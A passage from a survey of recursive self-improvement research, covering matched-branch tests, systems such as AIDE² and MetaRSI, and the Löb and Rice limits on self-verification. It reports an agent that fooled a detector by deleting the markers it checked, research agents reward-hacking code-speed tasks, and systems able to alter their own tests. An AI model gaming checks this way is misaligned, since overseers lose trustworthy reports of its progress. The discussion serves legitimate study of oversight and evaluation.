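A matched-branch test fills in the lower left cell. Experimenters make two copies of $S_1$, let the old improver work on one and the new improver on the other, and give both the same budget. If $g(S_1, I_1)$ is larger than $g(S_1, I_0)$, the new improver is better, at least from that starting point.

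*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends freezing both improvers before testing them. They can then learn from the same data, which tests how well they use it, or each can collect its own, which also tests how well they look for it. *From Grind to Grasp* allows two kinds of success, a larger gain from the same resources or the same gain for less work, and a new improver can achieve one without the other.

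Many researchers instead run the whole process twice, once with an improver that changes and once with a frozen one. This shows whether letting the improver change gives better results over a full run. But the two runs soon produce different systems, so the comparison doesn't show that a late improver does better than an early one when both start from the same system.

Matched-branch tests, which compare the old and new improvers from identical starting points on equal budgets, are rare. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies whose authors described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claimed a better improver, and only four had run such a test. The new improver won in three of the four, and the other had mixed results. The evidence is weaker in one of the three wins, where AI judges reported improvement but scores stayed flat on two benchmarks that check answers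 by running code. The sample probably also favours success, since people whose new improver did no better have less reason to claim that it did.

### The first attempts

The mixed result came from STOP, the 2024 program that edits the program it uses to improve code but leaves the underlying language model unchanged. Its rewritten improver did better than the original with GPT-4, but not with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. So the rewriting helped only when the model was good enough to make use of it.

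Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help, but it uses tests instead of proof. The team compared it with a version whose improver stayed fixed, but this comparison is not a matched-branch test.

They also saw a test go wrong in a side experiment meant to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they had not used. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector looked for, so the detector missed the false claims. An improver that accepted this change would have recorded progress that had not happened.

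"Huxley-Gödel Machine", a 2026 successor, tests Zhang and colleagues' assumption that a better coder is also a better self-modifier. It finds that an agent's own score can differ from how well its descendants perform, so the system chooses which agents to develop by their descendants' success. This measure is closer to what matters for self-improvement, though a line of agents may also succeed because its founder's code was easy to extend.

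Another 2026 system, Hyperagents, can also rewrite the routine that proposes its changes. Its developers measure this improver separately. According to *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), they freeze it, let it produce new task-solving agents, choose the best one on validation tasks and then measure that agent on test tasks. But when they moved an evolved improver to new tasks, they moved its task-solving agent too, so Chen and colleagues do not count the experiment as a matched-branch test.

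### AIDE²: a better research agent

Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco AI ran the most detailed test of this kind on AIDE², a two-loop system they released in September 2026.

In the inner loop, a research agent receives a program and a score to raise, such as the accuracy of a model the program trains. It edits the program until it has spent a fixed sum of money, then submits one version. The agent sees a public score while it works, but its mark for the task depends on hidden data. Its grade is the average of its marks on tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and building agent harnesses.

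In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier research agents and their grades, then rewrites the best one. If the rewrite gets a higher grade, it becomes the new best. The language models stayed the same (Claude Opus 4.7 in the outer loop and Gemini 3 Flash in the inner one), so all the gains came from the harness.

The outer loop proposed 99 rewrites in eight days and accepted seven. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by a research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years.

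The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of improvement by itself. Chen and colleagues calculate that a loop that tries 99 useless changes, and keeps any whose noisy score beats the best so far, will accept 4.2 of them on average. Srikanth and colleagues completed three runs, which accepted seven, two and four rewrites, an average of 4.3. The calculation assumes that the errors in the scores are independent, and some of the real proposals were too buggy to receive a grade. Statistical rules for accepting changes can reduce the number of useless changes accepted, but AIDE² kept the version with the highest grade.

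The better evidence comes from four outside benchmarks that had no influence on which rewrites survived:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, contest problems in optimisation | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench, machine-learning competitions | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench, machine-learning research code | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |
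| WeatherBench 2, weather forecasting | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The figures after ± are standard errors. The final agent clearly beat the starting agent on the first three, so luck in choosing rewrites can't explain the whole gain. The weather result is striking because the loop had never used a task of that kind, but it comes from only one task, with three attempts per agent.

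The final agent's advantage over the human-built agent is less clear. Its lead is too small to mean much on FML-Bench and modest on MLE-Bench. Its lead is large on ALE-Bench, but there the human-built agent did no better than the starting agent, a stripped-down version of an older Weco agent.

The accepted changes look like ones a good engineer might make. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring attempt and put its whole history into every prompt. The final agent divides its attempts among five strategies and regularly tries a different strategy on its best solution. It also reads a short summary instead of the full history, which made its prompts about 7 to 50 times smaller and left more of the budget for new attempts.

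One rule it added was supposed to stop the agent from choosing a solution with a lucky score, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the benchmark runs, it never changed the choice.

### Less cheating, as a side effect

Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. They asked the agents to speed up small pieces of code for graphics chips, scored each piece on how fast it ran alone, and then put the code into real training programs. They counted a case as reward hacking if the code ran more than 2% faster alone but crashed or lost over half of that speed-up in real use.

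The starting agent did this in 55% of cases and the final one in 32%, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. The grade did not directly reward this, although the use of hidden data did favour solutions that worked beyond the public test. There were only 38 cases, so the final agent and the human-built one differ by just three. The fall from 21 cases for the starting agent to 12 for the final one is more convincing, but no one knows which rewrites caused it.

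One task's scoring script marked every test case as failed if any one of them crashed, and the final agent included a patch that fixed this. The patch was helpful, but it also shows that an agent's own code could affect how the experiment scored it, a fault the loop could have exploited.

### The ignition test

The human-built agent had made every proposal in the outer loop, so none of this shows that the new agent is better at improving agents. To test that, Srikanth and colleagues compared two matched branches in what they call an ignition test. Both branches started from the research agent that was best after 50 steps of the main run. In one branch, that agent also took over the outer loop, while in the other the human-built agent kept running it. Each branch had three runs of 50 steps.

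The average final grade was 0.780 with the new agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-built one, so the new agent produced no more improvement on the same budget. It may have been faster, though, since it got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because the three runs per branch varied too much to support either conclusion, and more runs would have cost too much.

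The branches may also have had little room left to improve. Their average grades ended within 0.004 of the main run's 0.778. If about 0.78 is the highest grade that a better harness can get from this language model on these tasks, two improvers of very different quality would end with about the same grade. A test that left more room for improvement, or one that measured how much work each improver needed, could tell them apart.

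The result still counts against the idea that a better research agent is automatically a much better improver. It is also mildly encouraging for self-improvement, since an agent discovered by a loop could do the outer-loop job about as well as one that people had spent two years building.

### MetaRSI: a better improver with shrinking gains

Tan, Sun and colleagues (September 2026) obtained a clearer result with MetaRSI, described in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*. MetaRSI can change the training data, the harness and the model's weights. It changes the weights by training adapters, which are small add-on sets of numbers, always starting from the same base model.

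The improver has several levels. One part proposes changes of each kind, such as a new instruction or training example. A scheduler decides which kind to try next, and can also rewrite the instructions that guide the proposals. After each complete cycle, or term, a meta agent revises the scheduler's instructions. Nothing revises the meta agent, and no part of the system can edit the final tests.

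The same language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, was used in every role, so the training didn't rely on a stronger model. In the first term, MetaRSI raised the model's average score on four benchmarks of coding, science and mathematics by 10.9 points. The best fixed order of the same three kinds of change added 7.3 points, so MetaRSI's choice of order accounted for about a third of the gain.

Tan and colleagues then gave the original and updated improvers separate copies of the improved system and the same budget. The original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2, so the updated improver's gain from that starting point was about 1.5 times as large. Its gain was larger on all four benchmarks, by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Tan and colleagues accounted for the meta agent's revisions separately from this budget.

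The improver was getting better, but its job had also become harder, so its gains fell from 10.9 points in the first term to 7.2 in the second. Anyone who saw only those gains might have wrongly concluded that it was getting worse.

The figures also show how much better it would have needed to be. With the old improver, moving from the original system to the improved one cut the gain from 10.9 to 4.9, or to 45% of its former size. Updating the improver multiplied that smaller gain by 1.47:

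$$10.9 \times \frac{4.9}{10.9} \times \frac{7.2}{4.9} \approx 10.9 \times 0.45 \times 1.47 \approx 7.2$$

The new improver would have had to be about 2.2 times as good as the old one to keep gaining 10.9 points per term. So this kind of loop can accelerate only if the improver gets better faster than the remaining problems get harder.

Over five terms, the system gained 26.2 points with updates to the improver and 20.7 without them:

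| | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in term 2 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Gain in term 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| First term with a gain of no more than 1.5 points | 4 | 5 |
| Terms needed to gain 20 points | 4 | 2.5 |

Updating the improver made progress faster and delayed the plateau by one term, but didn't prevent it. After term 2, the two branches were no longer working on the same system, so the later figures don't measure how much better the improver was becoming. Researchers would have to run a new matched-branch test after each term to find out whether the updated improver's advantage grows.

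Tan and colleagues think the gains shrink because the loop has little to draw on except what its model can already do. Better data, a better harness and further training can bring out abilities that the model rarely shows, but the system can't teach itself facts it has no access to. They call such a system an amplifier and say that lasting progress needs information from outside sources, such as experiments, documents or expert advice.

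The tests themselves may be another reason the gains shrink. When six leading models improved their own harnesses on a benchmark of command-line tasks, they gained an average of 7.3 points in the first term, 2.8 in the second and 1.2 in the third. By then the top four scored about 94%, which left little to gain. The 35-billion-parameter model had more room overall, but points may still become harder to gain as fewer easy questions remain. The shrinking gains are therefore consistent with diminishing returns, but they can't show how quickly returns would diminish on research problems with no maximum score.

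An improver can also learn how to spend a limited testing budget. *Drafting Agents, Not Just Tokens* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes SpecRSI, which trains the part that chooses between writing another version of an agent and testing the existing versions. Across twenty language models, SpecRSI scored 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points higher than MetaRSI. This compares two different systems, so it doesn't show whether SpecRSI's improver got better with training.

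### A model that edits its own weights

Most of these systems leave the model's weights alone or change them by ordinary training. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, let a model choose how to change its own weights. They gave Qwen3.5 27B, an openly available model, access to its weights and its marked answers to practice math problems, and let it run itself a limited number of times. They blocked the usual training methods, so the model had to decide where to make a change and write the code to do it.

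One tool that they provided weakens a pattern in the model's internal activity. If $W$ is a matrix of weights and $u$ is a direction of length 1 that represents the pattern, the edited matrix is

$$W' = W - \alpha\, u u^{\top} W$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, the matrix contributes 30% less in that direction and as much as before in every perpendicular direction. To use this well, the model has to work out which direction is associated with its mistakes.

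A common mistake was failing to finish an answer. In one example, the model repeated the same sentence 549 times before reaching its length limit. Its best edit reduced such failures and raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The instructions had asked for an edit that would reduce these failures, so the gain probably came more from finishing answers than from learning new mathematics. Still, the improvement is in the weights, so it requires no extra prompt or computation for each answer.

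The model could also repair a damaged copy of itself. Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix in the copy with noise, which left it unable to solve the problems. The undamaged model found the fault and edited the copy without reading the original weights. The copy's accuracy rose from 0% to 33% on unseen text problems, and it recovered 83% of the original model's accuracy on image tasks not used during the repair.

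Model size made a large difference. The models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters damaged themselves when they tried to edit their weights. The 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, made no edit. Similarly, in STOP, rewriting the improver helped GPT-4 but not weaker models. The results here also fit Yudkowsky's idea of a threshold below which a system can't find worthwhile changes. But four models from one family are too few to show where such a threshold lies or how sharp it is.

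Fan and colleagues report that the model in use improved over eight sessions and never got worse. The model withdrew its edit in five of those sessions. Every session started from the original weights, so an edited model never made the next edit, and the edit from session 8 replaced the earlier ones instead of building on them. The improvement came from repeated attempts to edit the same original model.

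By the definition used here, this is self-improvement but not yet recursive self-improvement, even though it reaches a deeper layer than AIDE² does. In a straightforward matched-branch test, the original and the edited model would each edit a fresh copy of the same weights, with the same tools and number of attempts. The sessions behind the largest gains took only a few hours on one graphics processor, so researchers could run far more repetitions than Srikanth and colleagues could. Nobody has reported whether the edited model does better at this task. It might, but simply because it is less likely to get stuck repeating itself.

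### What each system could change

The systems differ in how deep their changes went and in what people kept fixed:

| System | What could change | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver's code | The language model |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The language model and the procedure for choosing which agents to develop |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code, including the routine that proposes changes | The range of tasks and the outer process of selection and testing |
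| AIDE² | The research agent's harness | Both language models, the rule for accepting rewrites and, in the main run, the outer-loop agent |
| MetaRSI | Training data, harness, adapter weights and most of the improver's instructions | The base model, the meta agent and the final tests |
| SpecRSI | The agent's prompts, tools and workflows, and the weights of the improver | The tests and the method of training the improver |
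| Self-Rewriting | Chosen weights of the model | The model doing the editing, the tools and the marking |

Even a shallow change can affect both how well a system solves tasks and how well it improves itself. *Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name, built for Alibaba, in which only the instructions, skills and written memory can change. The same model uses them to solve tasks and to work out why earlier attempts failed, and it saves notes on how to learn better next time. With one model, the share of unseen legal tasks completed in full rose from 30% to 55%. That rise can't show whether the notes made the system better at learning or only better at solving tasks. A matched-branch test could show this by giving one copy of the system the later notes on learning and another copy the earlier ones, with everything else the same.

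The depth of self-improvement has so far mattered less than having room for improvement and a fair way to measure it. MetaRSI provides the clearest evidence of a system becoming a better improver. Its gain came from revising written instructions about what to try next, although the system could also train its model.

All the systems in the table kept at least part of their testing outside the loop. That makes the results easier to trust, but people still decided what counted as better. In 14 of the 90 studies that Chen and colleagues examined, the system could change its own tests or scoring rules, and eight of those reported no fixed outside standard to check the changes against. Without such a standard, a rising score may mean only that the scoring has become more lenient.

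## Can a system prove that its successor can be trusted?

A test score can rise by luck, or because a system exploits flaws in the test. A valid proof that a change is an improvement avoids both problems if its assumptions are true. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a self-improving program that relies entirely on proofs. Ten years later, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a logical obstacle that such a program meets when it tries to approve a successor that reasons the same way.

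### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. Its designers define "worth making" with a utility function $u$, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau=\text{now}}^{\text{end}} r(\tau)\right]$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, and $E$ is the average over everything that might happen. The machine works like this:

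1. Its designers give it axioms. These describe how the hardware moves from one state to the next, the machine's own initial program, the costs of its actions, what the designers know about the environment, and the utility function.
2. The machine runs two programs, a problem solver that deals with the world and a proof searcher.
3. The proof searcher produces possible rewrites along with attempted proofs. Every line of a proof has to be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so no invalid step can get in.
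4. The searcher looks for a proof that $u(\text{switch at } t_1) > u(\text{keep searching at } t_1)$. The time $t_1$ is slightly in the future, because checking a proof takes time.
5. If it finds such a proof early enough, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace the problem solver, the proof searcher or both.

In the comparison in step 4, "keep searching" includes every better rewrite that the searcher might find later, so the machine switches only if it can prove that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a switch globally optimal. This optimality is relative to the axioms, the utility function and the original proof searcher, and it assumes that the axioms are consistent.

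The machine could make deep changes to itself. If it had 100 years to live, it might prove that spending ten of them on building faster hardware would be worthwhile. It could even change its utility function, but only if the change scored higher under the old one. In a world where the best strategy was to press a lever forever, it might delete its own proof searcher.

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. One reason is that proving anything about the real world requires axioms about it. To prove that a delivery robot would earn more with a new route planner, someone would first have to describe the streets, traffic and customers formally, at least as probabilities.

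The search is also far too slow. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries all possible methods of finding a proof, giving shorter ones more time. If the programming language has 32 instructions and the right method is 20 instructions long, the search could take up to about $32^{20} = 2^{100}$ steps for every step the method needs. At a billion steps a second, that is 40 trillion years for each step of the method. The machine could speed up its searcher, but it would first have to find a proof that the faster version was better.

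Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove, but he doesn't think this should worry us, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". That is hard to accept, because people adopt unproved improvements all the time after trying them out. Schmidhuber has since co-authored Wang, Piękos and colleagues' *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which describes a system that does the same, using estimates where the original design required proofs.

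### The theorems of Gödel and Löb

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules for drawing conclusions from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if a consistent theory includes basic arithmetic and a program could list its axioms, then there are true statements the theory can't prove. He also proved, in his second theorem, that such a theory can't prove its own consistency.

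Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 is more general. Let $T$ be such a theory, let $\vdash$ mean "proves", and let $\Box\varphi$ be the statement "$T$ proves $\varphi$". Then

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

In words, $T$ can prove "if I prove $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true" only when it can prove $\varphi$ anyway.

For example, let $\varphi$ be "0 = 1". The statement "if $T$ proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that $T$ never proves that 0 = 1, so $T$ is consistent. If $T$ could prove this statement, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove that 0 = 1. Therefore, if $T$ is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

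The general proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Assume that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$.

1. Construct a sentence $L$ that means "if $T$ proves $L$, then $\varphi$".
2. Suppose $T$ proves $L$. Then $T$ can check that proof and so prove "$T$ proves $L$". Together, these two results give a proof of $\varphi$.
3. $T$ can carry out the reasoning in step 2 itself, so it proves "if $T$ proves $L$, then $T$ proves $\varphi$".
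4. By assumption, $T$ also proves "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$". It therefore proves "if $T$ proves $L$, then $\varphi$".
5. But that sentence is $L$. So $T$ proves $L$, and by step 2 it proves $\varphi$.

*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) concludes that a system that tries to verify itself cannot establish, as a general principle, that everything it proves is true.

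### Why an agent can't approve its equal

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, applies this to an agent that acts only when theory $T$ proves the action safe. Suppose the agent is considering whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. It might reason as follows:

1. The successor will take an action only if $T$ proves that the action is safe.
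2. If $T$ proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

The agent can prove the first line by reading the successor's code. The second line is the problem, because it has the form $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove it only for actions that $T$ already proves to be safe. If $T$ proved it for every possible action, $T$ would also prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones.

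If the agent instead checked each of the successor's future actions in advance, it would have to do the successor's thinking itself. But the point of building a more capable successor is to have it make decisions that the agent can't work out.

A stronger theory can vouch for a weaker one. Start with $T_0$ and build a series in which each theory adds the assumption that the one before it is right:

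$$T_{n+1} = T_n + \text{“whatever } T_n \text{ proves is true”}$$

An agent that uses $T_5$ can approve a successor that uses $T_4$, which can approve one that uses $T_3$, and so on down to $T_0$, where the chain ends. The successors may be faster and more skilled than their predecessors, and they lose only some of the logical assumptions that let them approve others.

The starting number can be a billion, which is as easy to specify as five, so the agent could approve a billion successors in turn. But the chain still ends, and the agents never come to trust their own way of reasoning.

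The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that a proof searcher should run twice as fast. But finding rewrites sooner helps only if the rewrites are good, so the proof seems to require the machine to trust its own later proofs. A rewrite whose benefits didn't depend on later rewrites would avoid this.

### Ways round it, and their costs

Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the obstacle. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses Andrew Critch's version of Löb's theorem for proofs of at most $k$ symbols. This version gives much the same result as the original when $k$ is large enough.

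The bounded theorem can also help programs cooperate. Suppose a program cooperates only if it finds a proof, of length at most $k$, that the other program will cooperate. When two copies of it meet, each one's cooperation depends on the other's, yet by the bounded theorem both find the proof and cooperate if $k$ is large enough. This works because finding the proof helps make its conclusion true. Proving that something is safe, such as a bridge, usually doesn't make it safer.

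Another approach is to give up certainty. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, *Understanding Trust*, 2025). Also in 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues described a system that can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradicting itself. No real computer could run this system, and its estimates of its own probabilities are accurate only to within a margin that can be arbitrarily small but never zero.

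Doubt also adds up over a long line of successors. If each handover independently had a 0.1% chance of going wrong, there would be only a 37% chance that a thousand in a row all went right. But as Schmidhuber points out, physical hardware makes mistakes, so even when a machine checks its proofs, they are very likely rather than certain to be correct.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes probabilistic reasoning more realistic by allowing for limited thinking time. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has had time to prove or disprove them. For example, it might give each possible value of a distant digit of pi a probability of 10% until it calculates the digit.

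The method works like a betting market. Simple programs buy and sell bets on statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. The prices must be set so that no efficient program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Demski and colleagues say the method has properties that help with self-referential reasoning. But its early beliefs can be almost anything, so it offers little reassurance to an agent that has to approve a successor soon. It also doesn't specify how the agent should act on its beliefs.

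### Trust that lasts

An agent's decision theory can give it a reason to adopt a different one. Suppose someone who can predict an agent perfectly flips a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if it would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the flip, being an agent that would pay is worth $45 on average. Once the coin has landed on heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so under most decision theories it should refuse. An agent that follows one of these theories would therefore want to change itself before the flip so that it would pay.

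Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. Such an agent pays, so it has no reason to rewrite itself in this case. Demski and colleagues look for general conditions under which an updateless agent never prefers to change itself. When those conditions hold, they say the agent's properties "tile", because the same pattern repeats over time.

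Their first result concerns an agent that chooses one complete plan for every situation it might face. For any plan that includes self-modification, another plan produces the same behaviour without it. If rewards depend only on behaviour, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this agent doesn't have to trust anything, since it has already made all its later decisions.

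Demski and colleagues prove that an agent that handles one situation at a time, and so has to trust choices it hasn't yet worked out, also never strictly prefers to modify itself. But the proof relies on strong assumptions. Each self-modification can change the response to only one situation and can't trigger another self-modification. This rules out rewriting the improver, the case that matters most for recursive self-improvement. The agent must also estimate the value of its best future choice at least as highly as if it already knew what that choice was. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

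Some later working notes, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, relax the last of these assumptions. If the agent's estimate is off by some amount, then self-modification can look better than it should by at most that amount, because the proof doesn't magnify the error. But the error has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns, and the calculation doesn't show that it will. Demski's current project, according to MATS's page *Abram Demski*, uses one logical inductor to represent human progress and another to represent AI progress, and asks when the first should trust the second. (MATS is a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers.)

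Even a perfect tiling theorem would show only that an agent keeps its properties, which could include bad aims.

### What Rice's theorem forbids

Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about itself. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no program can correctly decide, for every program it receives, whether that program has a particular property. This holds for any property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack.

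Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, apply the same kind of reasoning to a gate that accepts or rejects proposed successors. They want the gate to accept every real improvement and nothing else, and always to reach a decision. To show that no such gate exists, they build a successor that contains a copy of the gate and does the following:

- It asks the gate for its verdict on the successor itself.
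- If the verdict is "accept", it does the task badly.
- If the verdict is "reject", it does the task well.

The gate is wrong whatever it decides. Letting it make random choices doesn't solve the problem, because if it were right at least two-thirds of the time on every successor, an ordinary program could always find the correct verdict by working through all the gate's possible coin flips and taking the majority. Asking the gate to find just one improvement among the proposals, rather than judge them all, doesn't help either.

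The result still allows for a cautious gate that rejects any change without a valid proof. Such a gate would reject the awkward successor above and so miss a real improvement, but it would never accept a bad change as long as its axioms were true.

Rice's theorem also doesn't rule out proofs about a particular program, and a program can be written to make such proofs easier. Suppose the last instruction in a program replaces any output above 100 with 100, and nothing can bypass it. Then no output exceeds 100, however complicated and unpredictable the rest of the code is. A self-improving system could rewrite everything before that instruction without anyone having to prove the limit again.

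*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that no general method can decide in advance whether a safety certificate will survive a system's next rewrite. Checking again after the rewrite leaves a period in which the new system acts without a certificate. Adding supervisors doesn't solve the problem if they can rewrite themselves too, since each of them raises the same question. But a supervisor doesn't have to be able to rewrite itself. A small, fixed proof checker can verify a proof written by a much more capable system, and can require that proof before the change goes ahead.

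A gate can also use a weaker test, in which it runs each of a limited number of proposals for a limited time. Moser and colleagues show that this can reliably find a proposal that scores better within those limits. But they also construct a series of successors in which every step raises this limited score and lowers the true one. Something similar could happen if each new version of an AI model memorised one more test answer while getting worse at everything the test left out.

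### Is there an introspection threshold?

The theorems of Gödel, Löb and Rice limit what a system can verify. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang propose a different kind of limit in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026). They suspect that self-improvement can continue without outside help only if a system can simulate its own workings well enough to see what to change.

The idea comes from John von Neumann's work on machines that build other machines. He thought that machines below some level of complexity could build only simpler ones, while those above it could build equally or more complex ones. To reproduce, such a machine needed a full description of itself that it could both copy and follow. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang construct a software equivalent, a program that reads its own code, simulates itself for a fixed number of steps, evaluates the result and writes a successor.

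They prove that such a program, given suitable rules for modifying itself, can turn into any other program through a series of rewrites. They also prove that it is equivalent to a Gödel machine if its evaluator accepts only proofs and its modifier searches for them. Finally, they prove that the program can't make a safety rule permanent by storing it in its own code, because it could rewrite that code too. A rule that must hold unconditionally has to be enforced by something outside the program that it can't alter.

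The threshold is only a conjecture, and the proofs give it limited support. They show that a self-contained program needs a full description of itself to be able to make any chosen change anywhere in its code, but useful self-improvement requires much less than that. In the proof that every program is reachable, the evaluator accepts everything while the system counts through all possible texts, so reaching one particular text of 300 binary digits could take around $10^{90}$ rewrites. The proof does not show that the system would improve along the way.

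Today's language models have at most what Zhang, Yuan and Zhang call "quasi-introspection". In one of the experiments they review, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Another study, of 21 models, found no such advantage in judgements about language. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also point out that a model's weights are far too large to fit into the text it can read at once.

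Yet the Qwen model that edited its own weights improved without a complete model of itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang could correctly reply that it depended on people for its tools and marked answers, but that reply would make the threshold a condition for complete independence rather than for improvement.

### How much this limits real systems

None of these theorems stops a system from improving itself. Existing self-improving agents accept changes that score well on tests, so they never need a theory to prove that its own conclusions are true. But they have no guarantee that the next change, or a later one, won't make things worse in some way the tests don't cover.

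To prove that a successor is safe, people would need an exact definition of "safe" and a successor whose workings they could reason about. For a neural network with billions of weights and a requirement such as honesty, they have neither. This, rather than Löb's theorem, is the main reason AI companies lack such a proof. They would still have to rely on testing even if someone found a perfect way around the theorem.

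The theorem would matter more to anyone who wanted to let a system rewrite all of itself indefinitely without supervision, including the part that checks the rewrites. A more modest design would keep a simple proof checker outside the system and never let the system change it. The checker's theory would not have to prove its own soundness, because people would already have decided to trust it. This limits how deep self-improvement can go, since the checker can't improve, but it gives reliable answers to narrow questions such as which files a successor can alter. People would still have to test whether the successor has good judgement.

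## Can a system judge its own work well enough to improve?

A system that can't prove its changes are good needs another way to judge them, and that method helps only if it approves right answers more often than wrong ones. If a model approves every answer it writes, keeping only the approved answers changes nothing. If it approves nine-tenths of its right answers and nine-tenths of its wrong ones, it discards a tenth of its answers without raising the proportion that are right.

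A useful judge must have information that the proposer lacked or didn't use. Liu and colleagues distinguish feedback from people, from the environment and from AI models. The environment is often the best source because its results don't depend on what the proposer believed. For example, a forecast can be checked against the next day's weather. A proof checker applies fixed rules, however persuasive an argument is. People can judge almost anything, but they are slow and expensive.

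Running a program shows whether it works, but only in the cases someone thought to test. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* cites an experiment in which a coding agent's existing tests caught only 25% of the revisions that changed its behaviour. A specially designed set caught 60% and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless revisions. Chen and colleagues mention a robotics project in which new skills kept passing their tests while the robot never completed its task. An agent can also learn to pass tests without doing the job, as AIDE²'s research agents sometimes did.

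The remaining source is the model itself, if it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. People often are, and someone stuck on a crossword clue may know the answer as soon as they see it.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this advantage into a number. Let $f$ be the model that answers and $g$ the model that judges. $J(f)$ is the average score of $f$'s answers, and $f_g$ stands for those answers after $g$ has filtered them, or given the better ones more weight. In slightly simplified notation, the generation-verification gap is

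$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

When one model does both jobs, the gap is what it can gain from its own judgement. Suppose it answers 60% of questions correctly, and accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Among the answers it accepts, the proportion that are right is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.54}{0.66} \approx 0.82$$

The gap is therefore about 22 percentage points. Training the model on the accepted answers preserves the gain, except for any part the model fails to learn.

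A second round may add nothing. If the judge always accepts the same mistakes, only those remain after the first round, and it will accept them all again. The gap is then zero and accuracy stays at 82%.

Song and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2024, when they trained four models of different sizes on answers to school mathematics problems that the models had written and approved themselves. The gap almost vanished within two or three rounds, and it didn't last longer in the larger models. The models' answers also became less varied. The models were more likely to be right on a single attempt, but less likely to be right at least once in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and so learned to stop producing them.

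The gap also depended on the task. On factual questions it was below one percentage point for every model in the main comparison, since a model that never learned a fact can't check answers about it either. For small sudoku puzzles, checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in, but it still requires some skill, and only the largest models benefited. Filtering the answers of a model with 72 billion parameters raised the share of puzzles it solved from 9% to 26%, while smaller models in the same family gained nothing.

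When Song and colleagues had one model judge another's answers, a stronger judge increased the gain from filtering those answers, while a stronger answerer reduced it because better models make mistakes that are harder to spot. Today's models are far more capable, so the model size at which self-checking begins to work has probably changed, but a model still can't filter out mistakes it can't detect.

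### Revising an answer without help

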